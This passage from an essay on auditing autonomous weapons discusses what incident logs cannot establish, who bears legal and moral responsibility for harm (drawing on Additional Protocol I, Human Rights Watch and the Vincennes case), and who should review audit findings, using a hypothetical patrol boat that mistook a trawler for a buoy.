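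Logs make this kind of finding more likely, because they record the position of a throttle lever to the second but nothing about the meeting where engineers decided what the lever should do after a lost link. The people whose actions are easiest to reconstruct tend to get the blame, so an auditor should collect design documents, hazard analyses and test results as carefully as flight data.

### What a perfect log cannot settle

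Suppose the loitering munition's log survived and showed that the munition struck the radar truck at 20:14, inside its time and area limits, without ever losing track of it. The attack was within orders but may still have been unlawful, depending on whether the truck was a military objective and how much civilian harm the commander expected. Lawyers judge such decisions on the information reasonably available at the time, so the auditor needs the commander's intelligence file as well as the munition's log. Because of the duty to cancel an attack, the auditor also has to know what people ashore learned after the link failed and whether they could have acted on it.

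The log also cannot show what the sensors missed. If a family was sheltering behind the truck, the camera may have recorded only the truck, and a log with no people in it would be accurate but badly misleading. Hospital records, satellite pictures and people who live nearby can fill such gaps, so the auditor should seek outside evidence even when the log is complete and every fingerprint matches.

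A log also cannot show whether the authorisation was reasonable. Suppose the patrol boat's software mistakes one small vessel in 200 for a buoy, and the boat meets 30 small vessels a night. It will make at least one such mistake on about one night in seven (1 − 0.995³⁰ = 14 percent). A year of logs could establish that rate quite well, but whether a commander should accept it near fishing crews is a judgement about other people's safety.

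Even a person's reasons for a decision can remain unclear. After reviewing the same Vincennes tapes, Crowe thought the false report of a descent was unlikely to have settled the captain's decision, but General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought it "may have been pivotal".

### Who answers for the harm

Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) lists accountability among the main concerns about fully autonomous weapons. It proposes a ban that would cover, for example, complex systems whose learning algorithms produce "unpredictable or inexplicable effects". Critics of these weapons argue that nobody could fairly be blamed for what they do. Courts generally convict people of war crimes only if they meant to do wrong, knew about it or recklessly ignored the risk. The operator did not choose the target, the commander could not foresee the particular error,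 and the programmers wrote their parts of the software years earlier with no particular battle in mind. Punishing the machine would be pointless. Critics conclude that it would be unjust to convict any of these people, and that the victims would get no justice if nobody were convicted.

Devitt replies that commanders can take responsibility through the limits they approve in advance, and that a legal review after an incident can scrutinise those limits. But Devitt holds people morally responsible only if they decided freely, had the necessary knowledge and could reasonably foresee the consequences. Devitt also concedes that an advance agreement may not explain emergent behaviour, which nobody designed. Under Devitt's conditions, a commander is responsible for a badly drawn patrol area, but not for a hidden fault that nobody could have known about.

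A state can be held responsible even if no individual is found guilty. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. A Hague convention of 1907 contains much the same rule. Launching the machine is such an act, whatever the software does afterwards. The rule is a convincing basis for compensation but not for punishment. Victims may also have no court in which to claim, because states are usually immune from lawsuits in other countries over what their forces do in war.

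The Vincennes case weakens the critics' argument a little. People made every decision and the data were excellent, yet the inquiry found no negligent or culpable conduct by anyone in the US Navy. The defense secretary cancelled the only censure, a letter to one officer. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability. So deaths can go unpunished even when no autonomous weapon is involved. Critics can fairly answer that investigators could at least question the captain.

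Records strengthen Devitt's position most on later missions. On the night of the complaint, the commander could truthfully say that nobody knew the software confused trawlers with buoys. After the audit, anyone who read the findings, or should have, can no longer say that. If the same boat sails next month with the same software and the same exemption, another near miss is foreseeable, and the signature on the directive shows who accepted the risk.

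Records can also support the critics by showing that people died even though everyone followed a reasonable procedure. An auditor should then say that no individual is to blame, and the state should pay. But if a record is missing because the commander launched the boat with a broken recorder, the commander should answer for that decision, even if nobody can establish what the boat did.

### Who sees the audit

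Article 87 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make commanders prevent breaches by people under their control and, where necessary, suppress and report them. The Geneva Conventions require every state to search for people suspected of the gravest breaches and bring them to court. According to a Pentagon advisory board quoted in *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021), the US Department of Defense has more than 10,000 military and civilian lawyers. Their work includes helping to run programmes for reporting alleged violations through the chain of command, and advising on investigations and discipline.

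These duties depend on somebody noticing a possible violation, and nobody was aboard the patrol boat to notice one. The boat's own report listed no departures from plan. The navy should therefore have someone outside the unit read the log after every use of force, every complaint and every breach the measurements reveal. That person should also read the logs of a few randomly chosen uneventful nights, since a night may look uneventful only because the software missed something.

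One weakness of reporting through the chain of command is that the report may go to the officer who signed the orders. The lawyers who advise on it serve in the same hierarchy. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. The dismissals did not change the duty to report, but they may make other military lawyers more reluctant to press an unwelcome finding.

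Inspectors general and legislative committees can examine secret records, but they have to know what to ask for and often cannot publish what they find. American accident boards publish reports, but by law nobody may use a board's opinion about the cause as evidence in a civil or criminal case arising from the accident. This may encourage boards to be frank, though it means a victim who sues has to prove the cause again.

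Outside inspectors have even less access. Additional Protocol I set up an international fact-finding commission, but it can investigate only states that have accepted its authority, and it cannot publish its findings unless all the parties to the conflict ask it to. There are no inspectors for autonomous weapons, and at the November 2026 review conference states put off deciding whether to have a binding treaty that could provide for them.

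Secrecy can also hide the standard for judging an action. The public version of the Vincennes inquiry gives the airliner's altitude minute by minute but omits most of the rules of engagement, so readers can follow the flight closely but cannot check whether the captain obeyed those rules. Publishing the patrol boat's track while withholding the 500-metre limit would create the same problem.

Delay is also a problem. The Kanoya inquiry ended 21 months after the crash. If the patrol boat's software changed every three weeks, about 30 new versions would have appeared in that time, and boats might have kept mistaking trawlers for buoys. The navy should send an interim finding to the commanders of similar boats within days, even if the full audit takes months.

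The navy could tell the skipper how close the boat came and for how long, what its distance limit was, that the gun stayed locked, and that the software had mistaken the trawler for a buoy. The skipper does not need the recognition model or the patrol plan. The navy should also name an outside reviewer who has read the whole record and can confirm that its summary is accurate.
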